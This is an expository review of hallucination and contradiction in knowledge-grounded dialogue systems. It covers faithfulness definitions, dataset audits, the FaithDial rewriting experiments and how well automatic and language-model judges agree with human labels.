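# Hallucination and contradiction in dialogue systems given background knowledge, and training on distractor knowledge

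## Dialogue with supplied knowledge, and the ways a reply can depart from it

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system is a program that converses with a person and bases its replies on a text supplied with the conversation. The text may be a sentence from Wikipedia, an article about a film, or a few lines describing a character for the program to play. Interest in these systems grew in the late 2010s. Neural networks could by then produce fluent small talk, but any facts in it came from their training, an approach that Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) called "generate and hope" in *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Present-day chatbots that search for documents before answering work on the same principle, now called retrieval-augmented generation.

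Even when a dialogue system is given the right text, its replies often add facts that the text does not contain, and sometimes they contradict it. Most of the literature calls both faults hallucination, a word that also covers errors in replies written without any supplied text. Some researchers have tried to correct these faults by training models on irrelevant or deliberately corrupted knowledge. How well that works depends on what one counts as a departure from the text and how one measures it.

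### The task

At each turn the model receives the conversation history H, which consists of the utterances so far, and the supplied knowledge K, a set of one or more passages. Its output is the next reply, u. A generative model writes u one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a piece of a word). At every step it assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary, given H, K and the words already written. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole reply:

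p(u | H, K) = p(w₁ | H, K) × p(w₂ | H, K, w₁) × p(w₃ | H, K, w₁, w₂) × …

Training uses recorded conversations between people. For each turn, it adjusts the model to lower the loss, −log p(u | H, K), where p(u | H, K) is the probability the model assigns to the reply the human speaker actually gave. A human reply with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and raising the probability to 0.1 lowers the loss to 2.3. Dinan and colleagues trained their generative models this way. In one version, they added a second term that rewards the model for picking the same passage as the human speaker, but this term does not constrain what the model then writes. Neither term measures whether u follows from K.

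Other systems choose from existing replies, usually the human replies in the training data, by ranking how well each fits H and K. Most of the early experiments include such ranking models alongside generative ones.

### Faithful, unsupported and contradictory replies

*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a dataset of the same name, defines faithfulness formally. A reply u is faithful to K if some non-empty subset Γ of K implies u, written Γ ⊨ u. "Implies" is meant in the logical sense that u is true in every possible situation where every sentence in Γ is true. A faithful reply must therefore rest on at least one passage and may combine several.

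Suppose a user asks how old Nintendo is, and the supplied knowledge is the sentence "Nintendo was founded on 23 September 1889". The table shows how several replies relate to that sentence, to a distractor about another games company (an intact passage that is irrelevant to the question), and to a corrupted version of the sentence that gives the wrong century.

| Supplied knowledge | Reply | Relation to the supplied knowledge | True in the world? |
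|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo was founded on 23 September 1889 | "Nintendo goes back to 1889." | supported | yes |
| the same | "Nintendo goes back to 1889 and began with playing cards." | partly unsupported | yes |
| the same | "Nintendo started in 1985." | contradiction | no |
| Sega was founded in 1960 (distractor) | "Sega started in 1960." | supported, but no answer | yes |
| the same | "Nintendo goes back to 1889." | unsupported | yes |
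| the same | "Nintendo started in 1960." | unsupported | no |
| Nintendo was founded on 23 September 1989 (corrupted) | "Nintendo started in 1989." | supported | no |
| the same | "Nintendo goes back to 1889." | contradiction | yes |

An unsupported statement is one that K neither implies nor rules out, while a contradiction is one that K rules out. The reply "Nintendo goes back to 1889" appears three times in the table, in a different class each time, even though its truth doesn't change. The reply that gives Sega's date to Nintendo is a realistic error, since Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, observed that dialogue models often mix up facts between two similar entities. That reply would be a contradiction if K contained both the Nintendo sentence and the Sega sentence.

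The row with "Sega started in 1960" shows a gap in the definition. Γ may consist of the distractor alone, so a reply that follows from an irrelevant passage counts as faithful. A reply also has to draw on the right passage, which the formal condition doesn't require. A second problem arises when K contains both the genuine sentence and the corrupted one. They can't both be true, so together they imply every reply, and every reply counts as faithful. To be workable, the definition has to limit Γ to passages that can be true together, and both "1889" and "1989" then count as faithful.

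Ordinary conversation also fits the definition poorly, because much of it states no facts. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a finer classification. It has a "generic" class for replies such as "Sounds good", a "partial" class for replies that mix supported and unsupported material, and an "uncooperative" class for replies that follow from the knowledge but do not fit the conversation, for instance because they recite the passage back. Even FaithDial's human editors did not follow their own rule literally. In one of its dialogues, the user asks whether the system surfs, and the knowledge is an encyclopaedic sentence on what surfing is. In the original reply, the system said it loved surfing. The editors' version explains that a virtual bot cannot surf and then paraphrases the sentence. Nothing in a definition of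 surfing implies that the speaker is a bot, but the FaithDial guidelines call for an honest admission of this kind, or of ignorance, where K has no answer.

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that condense news articles into one sentence, and they argued for tolerating additions that are factual and improve the summary. For example, a summary might correctly place an election in 2016 though the article never gives the year. But over 90% of the additions in their sample were wrong, which weakens the case for tolerance. That figure describes the summarizers of 2020, and a model with a larger and more accurate memory would presumably do better. FaithDial is stricter and confines the system to the available knowledge.

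The strict standard can reject true replies when K itself is false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town. If a user asks where, according to the document, the 2024 games took place, "Paris" is true but unfaithful. The strict standard applies here because the question asks about the document. If the user simply wanted to know where the games were, most people would prefer the true answer, and Bang and colleagues accept that the application must decide between following the input and getting the facts right. False knowledge is still valuable for research, because when the supplied sentence is true, an observer cannot tell whether a correct reply came from that sentence or from the model's memory.

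The terms for these errors also vary across the literature. Maynez and colleagues called an error "intrinsic" if it misrepresents material in the source and "extrinsic" if it adds material that cannot be inferred from the source. Dialogue researchers adopted these terms, roughly, for contradictions and unsupported statements. *RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a single reply about the film *X-Men 2*. The reply names Patrick Stewart as the director where the supplied facts name Bryan Singer (intrinsic), and adds the year 2004, which the supplied facts do not mention (extrinsic). The paper also counts a conflict with the dialogue history as intrinsic, whereas the FaithDial definition considers only K.

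Bang and colleagues then redefined both terms in *HalluLens*, where "intrinsic" covers any inconsistency with the input, including unsupported additions, and "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the model's training data. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt the new usage in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, while *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps the old one. The true remark about playing cards is therefore intrinsic in the first paper's usage and extrinsic in the second's. The terms "unsupported" and "contradictory" avoid this confusion.

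### How people wrote the conversations

Two datasets supply the conversations for most of the early experiments. In Wizard of Wikipedia, Dinan and colleagues paired crowdworkers as "apprentice" and "wizard". The apprentice played a curious learner and saw only the conversation. The wizard also saw Wikipedia paragraphs, which a search program retrieved at each turn using the topic and the last two utterances. These contained about 61 candidate sentences per turn. The wizard clicked on one sentence, or on an option for using none (6.2% of the time), and then wrote a reply. Later work calls the clicked sentence the gold knowledge.

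The instructions asked the wizard to inform the partner about the topic in an engaging way and not to parrot the sentence. As the paper reports them, they did not tell the wizard to leave out everything else. In one published example, the knowledge describes lifeguards who also carry out mountain rescues, and the wizard relays this accurately. Two turns later, the same wizard claims not to be a strong swimmer, which no Wikipedia sentence supports. Dziri, Milton and colleagues found unsupported material in more than 60% of the replies they examined. The "gold" label only records which sentence the speaker selected, so the reply may not follow from that sentence.

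The dataset has 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns, about nine per dialogue. Of these dialogues, 18,430 are for training and 1,948 are for validation, which researchers use to check a model during development. The test set has a "seen" group of 965 new dialogues on 533 topics that also occur in training, and an "unseen" group of 968 dialogues on 58 topics that occur in neither training nor validation. A model that only remembers what people tend to say about a topic should do worse on the unseen group. Reported counts of the topics differ. The paper's main text gives 1,365 and its appendix 1,431, while *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives 1,247, which is the number in the training set.

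The topics came from the other dataset, PersonaChat. Annotators matched its character descriptions to Wikipedia pages. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) had built PersonaChat in three stages, described in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. Crowdworkers first wrote 1,155 personas, each of at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" or "I like swimming". A second set of workers then reworded the personas, reusing few of the original words; "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". Finally, the researchers paired workers at random, gave each an original persona, and asked them to play the part while getting to know each other. Each worker saw only their own persona. After an early trial in which people talked mostly about themselves, the researchers told workers to ask questions as well as answer them. Software rejected messages that copied the persona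 outright.

The resulting dataset has 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 dialogues and 100 personas for validation, and 968 dialogues and 100 other personas for testing, so the test personas do not appear in training. A later version adds 100 personas and 1,015 dialogues for evaluation, according to *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (2024).

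A persona serves as knowledge in this task, although it is fiction and the worker who plays the vegetarian may eat meat. It is a text supplied with the conversation, and the reply should be based on it. One of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested received the persona sentences as part of its input, placed before the conversation. Using fiction makes the case simpler, because no fact in the world could compete with the text.

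Personas supply less of a conversation's content than Wikipedia sentences do. A persona's five sentences have to last a whole dialogue, and nobody recorded which of them, if any, a speaker used at a given turn. In one published dialogue, a speaker whose persona includes "I have four children" tells the partner that the children range in age from 10 to 21, although their ages are not in the persona. A speaker who never made up such details would be dull to talk to. Contradicting a persona, as when a vegetarian orders a steak, is therefore a more telling fault than adding to it.

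### The basic scores

Nearly all the experiments use the same four scores. Natural language inference (NLI) is the closest automatic counterpart to the definition of faithfulness. An NLI classifier takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. If the first text is the supplied knowledge and the second is the reply, these outcomes mean that the reply is supported, contradictory or unsupported. For the Nintendo sentence and "Nintendo started in 1985", a classifier might compute 0.02 for implication, 0.08 for neutrality and 0.90 for contradiction. Its verdict is the outcome with the largest value, in this case contradiction.

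The classifier's verdicts can be wrong, and how often depends on what it was trained on. Dziri and colleagues tested classifiers on replies from the FaithDial project that people had labelled as faithful or not. A classifier trained on MNLI, a general NLI collection, was right 81.6% of the time, while one trained on a collection of dialogue inferences was right only 30.9% of the time. On BEGIN, a separate benchmark of grounded dialogue, even a classifier trained on the FaithDial labels was right at most 71.6% of the time. A difference of a few points between two dialogue models on such a score is therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful than the other.

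Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the human's reply. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each word. If a three-word reply has word probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, but perplexities are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary. Dinan and colleagues found that a model without access to knowledge had a perplexity of 41.8 on topics seen in training and 87.0 on unseen ones. Their best model with the gold sentence had 23.1 and 32.8, so the knowledge helped more on unseen topics.

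Knowledge F1, introduced by Shuster and colleagues, measures the word overlap between the reply and the gold knowledge. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The Nintendo sentence has seven words and the reply "Nintendo was founded in 1889" has five. They share four, so the score is 2 × 4 / (7 + 5) = 0.67. Copying the sentence scores 1. One weakness is that a reply that contradicts the knowledge can score higher than a faithful one. If the year in the reply is changed to 1985, it still scores 0.50, while the faithful reply "The company goes back to the nineteenth century" scores 0 because it shares no words with the sentence.

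On real data, the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia score 0.359. Shuster and colleagues obtained 0.177 from the language model BART without knowledge and 0.612 with the gold sentence, so when the model has that sentence, it stays much closer to the wording than people do. But close wording is a poor guide to faithfulness. Dziri and colleagues compared two copies of the language model T5, one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and one on FaithDial's edited replies. The two models' replies overlapped with the knowledge almost equally, at 0.617 and 0.592, but human judges found hallucinated content in 55.8% of the first model's replies and 23.2% of the second's.

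Hits@1 measures how often a model ranks the true human reply first among 20 candidates, when the other 19 come from other dialogues. A model that succeeds on 102 of 200 turns has a Hits@1 of 102/200 = 0.51; guessing would give 1/20 = 0.05. (The 19 wrong candidates are also called distractors, but they are unrelated to distractor knowledge.) To score a generative model, one ranks the candidates by the probability it assigns to each. Wizard of Wikipedia uses a harder version, called Recall@1, with 99 wrong candidates.

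Zhang and colleagues' best ranking model had a hits@1 of 0.349 on PersonaChat without a persona and 0.511 with one. With the reworded personas it scored only 0.351, which suggests that nearly all of the gain came from matching words. Hits@1 is also a poor measure of contradiction, because the wrong candidates are replies drawn at random from other conversations. These are usually off the subject, so a model can reject them without checking them against the persona.

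## Human annotation of training conversations and model replies

If the human replies in the training data stray from the supplied knowledge, a model that imitates them well will stray too. Researchers have therefore hand-labelled samples of replies from both the training conversations and trained models.

### Replies written by people

In their 2022 audit, Dziri and colleagues randomly sampled replies from the training data of three datasets. The first was Wizard of Wikipedia, excluding turns where the wizard had selected no sentence. The second was CMU-DoG, in which people discuss a film using a section from Wikipedia. The third was TopicalChat, in which people discuss many subjects using facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. Two students with a background in linguistics judged whether each of 200 replies per dataset followed solely from the passage recorded for that turn. The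 unsupported classes in the table include contradictions, which the audit did not count separately.

| Human replies (%) | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Both together | Supported | Supported but uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| TopicalChat | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

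The combined rates are close, but people strayed from the passage in different ways. In Wizard of Wikipedia, they usually mixed information from the passage with something of their own. In CMU-DoG, they mostly ignored the passage, perhaps because some of them had to persuade the other person to watch the film, which invites opinions.

The annotators seldom disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 on CMU-DoG and 0.83 on TopicalChat. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. For example, if two annotators agree on 90% of replies and chance alone would give 60%, their kappa is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

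Four crowdworkers, chosen through a test and a pilot round, then labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. They found 74.4% wholly or partly unsupported, 12 points more than the linguists. The linguists' sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The crowdworkers probably applied a different standard for what counts as unsupported, and they also agreed less among themselves (a kappa of 0.75). The rate is therefore uncertain by about ten points, but both groups found that a clear majority of replies contained something the selected sentence did not support.

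Automatic checks gave similar results. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, ran simple checks on 73,571 wizard replies in the training set. A word list found that 44% were in the first person, and an NLI classifier predicted that the gold sentence implied only 23%, compared with the roughly 33% that the linguists had placed in the two supported classes. The pronoun count is a rough guide to faithfulness, because a first-person reply can be faithful. For example, the annotators in the audit classed as supported a reply in which the wizard doesn't know where dragons originated but does know that they feature in the myths of many cultures.

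### Replies written by models

Dziri and colleagues had the same two linguists annotate 200 replies from each of three models on each dataset. The models were GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI; DoHA, a version of BART that handles the document and the conversation separately; and CTRL, which is GPT-2 with extra input tokens that steer it towards objective, supported text.

| Replies by (%) | Wizard: wholly unsupported | Wizard: partly unsupported | Wizard: both together | Wizard: supported but uncooperative | CMU-DoG: both together | TopicalChat: both together |
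|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 8.5 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 3.6 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 7.1 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, 62.0% of human replies were wholly or partly unsupported by the passage, compared with 81.2% of GPT-2's. The paper mislabels this increase of 19.2 percentage points as a 19.2% amplification of "full hallucination". The rate of wholly unsupported replies rose by 46.3 points, while partly unsupported replies became rarer. People tended to add a remark of their own to a fact from the passage, and GPT-2 often produced the remark without the fact. For example, when a user asked about cinematography, GPT-2 replied that it was studying the subject and had practised photography for over 15 years.

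The paper also concludes that even models designed to reduce hallucination amplify it, but the evidence for this is weak. CTRL's combined rate exceeds the human rate by half a percentage point on CMU-DoG, which is one reply in 200, and by about three replies on TopicalChat. These differences could be due to chance, as could DoHA's excess on Wizard of Wikipedia. GPT-2's excess is too large to be due to chance on any of the three datasets. One weakness in all these comparisons is that the human replies came from the training conversations and the model replies from the test conversations.

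CTRL hallucinated far less than people on Wizard of Wikipedia, in 36.0% of its replies, but another 42.0% were supported and uncooperative. Most of those copied large parts of the passage without fitting them to the conversation. On the cinematography question, it repeated the dictionary-like definition almost word for word. Only 19.5% of its replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of the human replies.

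Results from Rashkin and colleagues complicate the claim that models amplify the hallucination in their training data. They also trained GPT-2 and T5 on Wizard of Wikipedia with the gold sentence as input. On familiar topics, their NLI classifier rated 34.2% of GPT-2's replies and 45.1% of T5's as supported. Both figures are higher than the 23% for the human training replies, so by this measure the models were more faithful than the people they imitated. Copying may explain part of the conflict, because NLI classifiers tend to mistake shared words for support. About 56% of the words in GPT-2's replies also appeared in the gold sentence, compared with 43% for people. The linguists' labels deserve more weight, but they cover only 200 replies from one trained copy of GPT-2. There is good evidence that models hallucinate at least about as often as their training data does. It is less certain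 how much hallucination they add and why, though the reasons may lie in the training objective or in how models sample words.

### Is the audit's standard too strict?

In the audit, opinions, feelings and personal experiences counted as hallucination unless the passage contained them. This "disclosure" accounted for 50.9% of the hallucination in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. In one example, the passage describes how time-travel stories work, and the wizard names a Harry Potter book as a favourite on the theme. Few people would call that a hallucination in a human speaker. Without disclosure, the rate for Wizard of Wikipedia would fall from 62% to roughly 30%, though this is only an estimate because one reply can contain both an opinion and an invented fact. Even agreement with the other speaker could count as hallucination. A wizard who agreed with a partner's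 remark about romance and then paraphrased the passage on love received the label "partial hallucination".

Such remarks are still worth counting. A wizard who praises a favourite book is probably telling the truth, but a program that learns to talk this way will claim tastes and experiences it does not have, as GPT-2 did when it claimed years of photography. The audit therefore fairly describes what a model learns from the data, though it is harsh on the wizards, who were instructed to be engaging.

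The annotators compared each reply with only one sentence, on average 27 words long. Dinan and colleagues' wizards had about 61 sentences on the screen but could mark only one. If a reply combined facts from two of those sentences, the annotators would class it as partly unsupported, although the wizard had invented nothing. Partly unsupported replies are the largest class in Wizard of Wikipedia, and the audit cannot show how many of them arose this way.

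This matters less in explaining what causes the fault in models. A model that receives only the gold sentence has no access to the rest of the wizard's screen. When the reply it must imitate contains a second fact, the model learns to add facts that are not in its input, regardless of where the wizard found them. Short passages also can't fully explain the high rates, since passages average 215 words in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat, and the share of unsupported replies is no lower in those datasets.

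### Rewriting the training replies

If unfaithful training replies make models unfaithful, training on more faithful replies should help. Rashkin and colleagues tested this by keeping only the training replies that avoided the first person, shared most of their words with the gold sentence and passed the NLI check. This left about 12,000 replies, a sixth of the total. The share of T5's replies that the classifier rated as supported rose from 45.1% to 91.9% on familiar topics. However, the researchers used the same checks to select the data and score the model, and no human judges rated it. The model may have become more faithful or only learned a style that satisfies the checks.

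FaithDial is a stronger experiment because people both rewrote the replies and judged the outcome. Dziri and colleagues took 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations in which the apprentice had spoken first. Ten trained crowdworkers went through them turn by turn, first deciding whether the wizard's reply was faithful to the gold sentence. If it was not, they had to replace the unsupported material with paraphrased information from the sentence. They added content to generic replies and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation. If the sentence did not answer the apprentice's question, they wrote a reply that acknowledged this and offered something from the sentence instead. They also adjusted the apprentice's next turn if it no longer made sense.

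The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the apprentice's. Three new workers then checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original data. The edited replies also regularly admitted ignorance. In a sample of 45 dialogues, 48% contained at least one question that the knowledge could not answer. Half of the admissions followed factual questions about the topic, 30% personal questions and 20% requests for an opinion.

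The researchers trained T5 on the original and on the edited conversations and had three people judge each of 200 replies per model. The table shows their judgments on the FaithDial test conversations, with two automatic scores for comparison.

| Measure | T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 trained on FaithDial | T5 trained on FaithDial with a contrastive objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, according to people | 55.8% | 23.2% | 19.9% |
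| Hallucinated, according to FaithDial's own critic | 46.5% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Consistency with the knowledge, according to Q² (higher is better) | 75.2 | 79.5 | 80.9 |

In human evaluation, models trained on the rewritten data hallucinated less than half as much, with about a third as much training data. Their faithful replies also scored higher as conversation. On a scale from 1 to 4, cooperativeness rose from 2.97 to 3.63 and engagingness from 1.72 to 2.33. The judges gave these scores only to faithful replies, so the scores don't describe the models' output as a whole.

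Edited test conversations could favour a model trained on edited data, but the advantage persisted on the original Wizard of Wikipedia test conversations, where the hallucination rate fell from 48.0% to 24.2%. It also carried over to datasets that FaithDial does not cover. On TopicalChat, T5 hallucinated in 71.4% of its replies when trained on TopicalChat itself and in 41.0% when trained on FaithDial. On CMU-DoG, the corresponding rates were 68.4% and 48.4%. Training on FaithDial made replies somewhat less cooperative on both datasets, by 0.46 points on TopicalChat and 0.14 on CMU-DoG.

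This is good evidence that the training replies are a major cause of hallucination. The editing removed unsupported content, discouraged copying, and taught the model to speak as a bot and admit what it did not know, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The training replies are also not the only cause, since only 5.6% of the checked FaithDial replies were unfaithful, yet the model trained on them hallucinated four times as often. Earlier training on the flawed data did no lasting harm. A copy of T5 trained first on Wizard of Wikipedia and then on FaithDial had a hallucination rate of 20.9%.

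The contrastive objective in the last column is an early use of corrupted knowledge in training. To obtain bad replies, Dziri and colleagues swapped verbs or names in the gold sentence and gave the altered sentence to a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. They added the wizard replies that annotators had labelled as hallucinated. The objective adds the following term to the loss:

−log [ exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′) ]

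Here c is a vector representing the conversation and the genuine knowledge, x⁺ represents the faithful reply, and the sum runs over the candidate replies, including up to eight bad ones. The term shrinks as c comes to match the faithful reply better than it matches the others. In this setup the corrupted sentence serves only to produce replies that the model should avoid. The human-judged rate fell by another 3.3 points, much less than the 32.6 points from rewriting the data. When the knowledge contained no answer, this model replied appropriately 83.2% of the time. The best-rated model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, which used a different training objective, did so 33.3% of the time.

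### How well automatic scores match human labels

The three measures in the FaithDial table give very different estimates of how much rewriting the data reduced hallucination. The reduction was nine-tenths as measured by the critic and rather more than half as judged by people, while the Q² score hardly changed.

The critic is an NLI-style classifier trained on FaithDial's labels. Its hallucinated examples were original wizard replies, and most of its faithful examples were edited replies. It could score well in part by recognizing the editors' style, which the FaithDial-trained models share. That would explain why it flagged 4.3% of one such model's replies, while people flagged 23.2%. The critic was right 86.5% of the time on its own test data and 71.6% of the time on BEGIN, whose replies do not come from FaithDial.

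Q² generates questions from the reply, looks for the answers in the supplied knowledge and compares them with the answers in the reply. From "Nintendo started in 1985" it might generate "When did Nintendo start?" If the knowledge has 1889, the answers differ and the reply gets a low score. The score can be too high when a reply mixes supported and unsupported material. Dziri and colleagues suggest that this is why the model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which mixed replies are common, scores well.

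Automatic scores are usually justified by their high correlation with human ratings. Rashkin and colleagues asked people to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5 and computed how well several scores correlated with the ratings (1 would be a perfect correlation). Lexical precision, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the gold sentence, had the highest correlation, at 0.83. The NLI classifier reached 0.68, and the absence of first-person pronouns alone reached 0.53. However, the researchers note that lexical precision would hardly change if a reply lost the word "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Lexical precision did well partly because the more faithful models in that study stayed close to the gold sentence's wording. Greater faithfulness does not always come with more word overlap. For example, training on FaithDial made T5 more faithful but hardly changed its word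 overlap.

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021) argues that a learned score can correlate with human ratings for the wrong reasons and then fail on new material. Its benchmark, BEGIN, contains 12,288 model replies with human labels. The automatic scores tested on it did not reliably separate supported replies from unsupported ones. They relied on shared words, so they were poor at distinguishing a faithful paraphrase from an unfaithful reply in similar wording, and they performed worse when the knowledge was long.

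Classifiers can also look better than they are if the test errors are artificial. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a classifier on several collections of labelled answers. It achieved an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, for which a language model had produced hallucinations on request, but only 66–69% on errors that models had made unprompted. F1 here combines precision (the share of a classifier's detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that it detects), and does not measure word overlap between texts. A critic that learns from artificially corrupted examples may therefore miss many natural errors.

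### Language models as judges

Researchers now often give a large language model the knowledge and the reply and ask whether the knowledge supports the reply. The best of these judges are clearly better than earlier classifiers. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tested them on 12 labelled collections covering summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, dialogue and other tasks. Averaging F1 for supported and unsupported claims, GPT-4o scored 76.1%, o3 82.1% and GPT-5.2 86.1%, against 75.6% for AlignScore, a specialized classifier from 2023. FaithLens, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters built for this task, scored 86.4% at under a hundredth of GPT-5.2's cost. GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 72.7% on one set of news summaries to 93.5% on another collection.

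Some of the remaining error comes from the human labels. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the collections because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. Long documents make labelling harder. Chen and colleagues, whose longest supplied text has 94,000 characters, collected up to six annotations per answer to make the labels more reliable.

People also tend to forgive a small error in a long text. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared human labels for whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. By the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In most comparisons, the human labels fitted the average of the sentence verdicts at least as well as they fitted this strict rule, which suggests that people accepted mostly correct summaries. When all five models flagged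 a sentence in a summary that people had labelled faithful, a closer reading confirmed the error in 61 of 78 cases. The 2022 dialogue audit is less exposed to this bias because its replies were short, its crowdworkers first had to say whether a reply contained anything unsupported, and it had a separate class for partial hallucination.

Zhang and colleagues found that the most accurate of their five judges, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of individual sentences. The least accurate, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on up to 29%. Longer replies give a judge more chances to make an error. If it wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences, independently of one another, it will flag at least one sentence in 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) of fully faithful four-sentence replies.

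Measured agreement between raters of conversational systems depends heavily on the statistic used. *SimXAI* (2026), a study of a system that explains other AI models' predictions in conversation, reports that a language-model judge agreed with people about 90% of the time on whether replies followed the supplied tool output. Raw agreement can mislead when unfaithful replies are rare. If two raters each passed 95% of replies at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of them. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions from university policy texts. GPT-5.4 and people gave similar average scores for how well the answers followed those texts (1.667 and 1.632 on a scale from 0 to 2), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.40 because they often disagreed about which answers were at fault.

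Other comparisons are even less favourable. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested seven language-model judges, an NLI classifier and word-overlap scores on answers to general questions, a different task from dialogue with supplied knowledge. All agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two humans agreed with each other. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that, on interview-style material, the judge marked down interpretations that people accepted as reasonable inferences and gave top marks to some that merely echoed the source. If judges do the same in dialogue, they will favour a model that recites its passage, which was CTRL's main failing.

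Better instructions and examples help judges rate faithfulness. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a judge that reads nine other summaries of the same article, with human annotations of their errors, before it rates a tenth. This judge outperformed existing detectors, but it needs annotated outputs for every source text, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than live conversation. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 matched human faithfulness labels best, but used Kimi for the full experiment because it was cheaper.

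Judge errors matter most for models that seldom hallucinate. Let h be the true share of unfaithful replies, s the share of these that the judge detects, and f the share of faithful replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

s × h + f × (1 − h).

A judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 reports a hallucination rate of 26% for a model that hallucinates in 20% of its replies, and 14% for one that hallucinates in 5%. The fourfold difference between the models shrinks to less than twofold, and most of the replies the judge flags for the better model are faithful.

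## What the training objective rewards

Rewriting the training replies made models more faithful, yet they still strayed from the supplied knowledge more often than the rewritten replies did. The training objective explains much of the data's influence, but not this excess. Training lowers the average loss over the N turns in the data:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(uᵢ | Hᵢ, Kᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the human reply at turn i. An unsupported reply counts as much towards L as a faithful one.

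### Matching the share of unsupported replies

With enough data and a flexible enough model, L is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Suppose that people stray from the passage in 62% of replies, as the linguists found in Wizard of Wikipedia, and that the model strays with probability q. The part of the loss that depends on q is

−0.62 log q − 0.38 log(1 − q).

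The loss is lowest where 0.62/q = 0.38/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.62. A model that strays in 62% of its replies therefore has the minimum loss, 0.66, while one that strayed in only 5% would have a loss of 1.88. The actual rate varies by situation, but a perfectly fitted model matches it in each situation and therefore overall. Held-out conversations contain the same mixture, so a researcher who picks the model version with the lowest loss on them is selecting against faithfulness.

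### What reading the knowledge is worth

A model could also ignore K and predict replies from the history alone. The most that reading K can lower the loss is the difference between the best possible loss without K and the best possible loss with it. This difference is the mutual information between u and K given H:

I(u; K | H) = average of log [ p(u | H, K) / p(u | H) ]

Suppose the reply "Nintendo goes back to 1889" has a probability of 0.001 given the history alone and 0.1 with the Nintendo sentence added. Reading the sentence lowers the loss on that reply by log 100, or about 4.6. It doesn't change the loss on "I loved their games as a child", which has a probability of 0.01 either way. If one reply in ten is like the first and the rest are like the second, the only incentive to use K is an average reduction in loss of 0.46.

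The perplexities for Wizard of Wikipedia give a rough idea of the real figure. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss per word, so on familiar topics the loss was 3.73 for a model without knowledge and 3.14, or 16% lower, for one with the gold sentence. On unseen topics it was 22% lower. Most of the loss comes from things the sentence doesn't determine, such as phrasing and what the speaker chose to talk about. But the two models may have differed in more than their access to knowledge. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), which measures the same kind of gain for translation programs, recommends using a single model with and without the context to avoid this problem.

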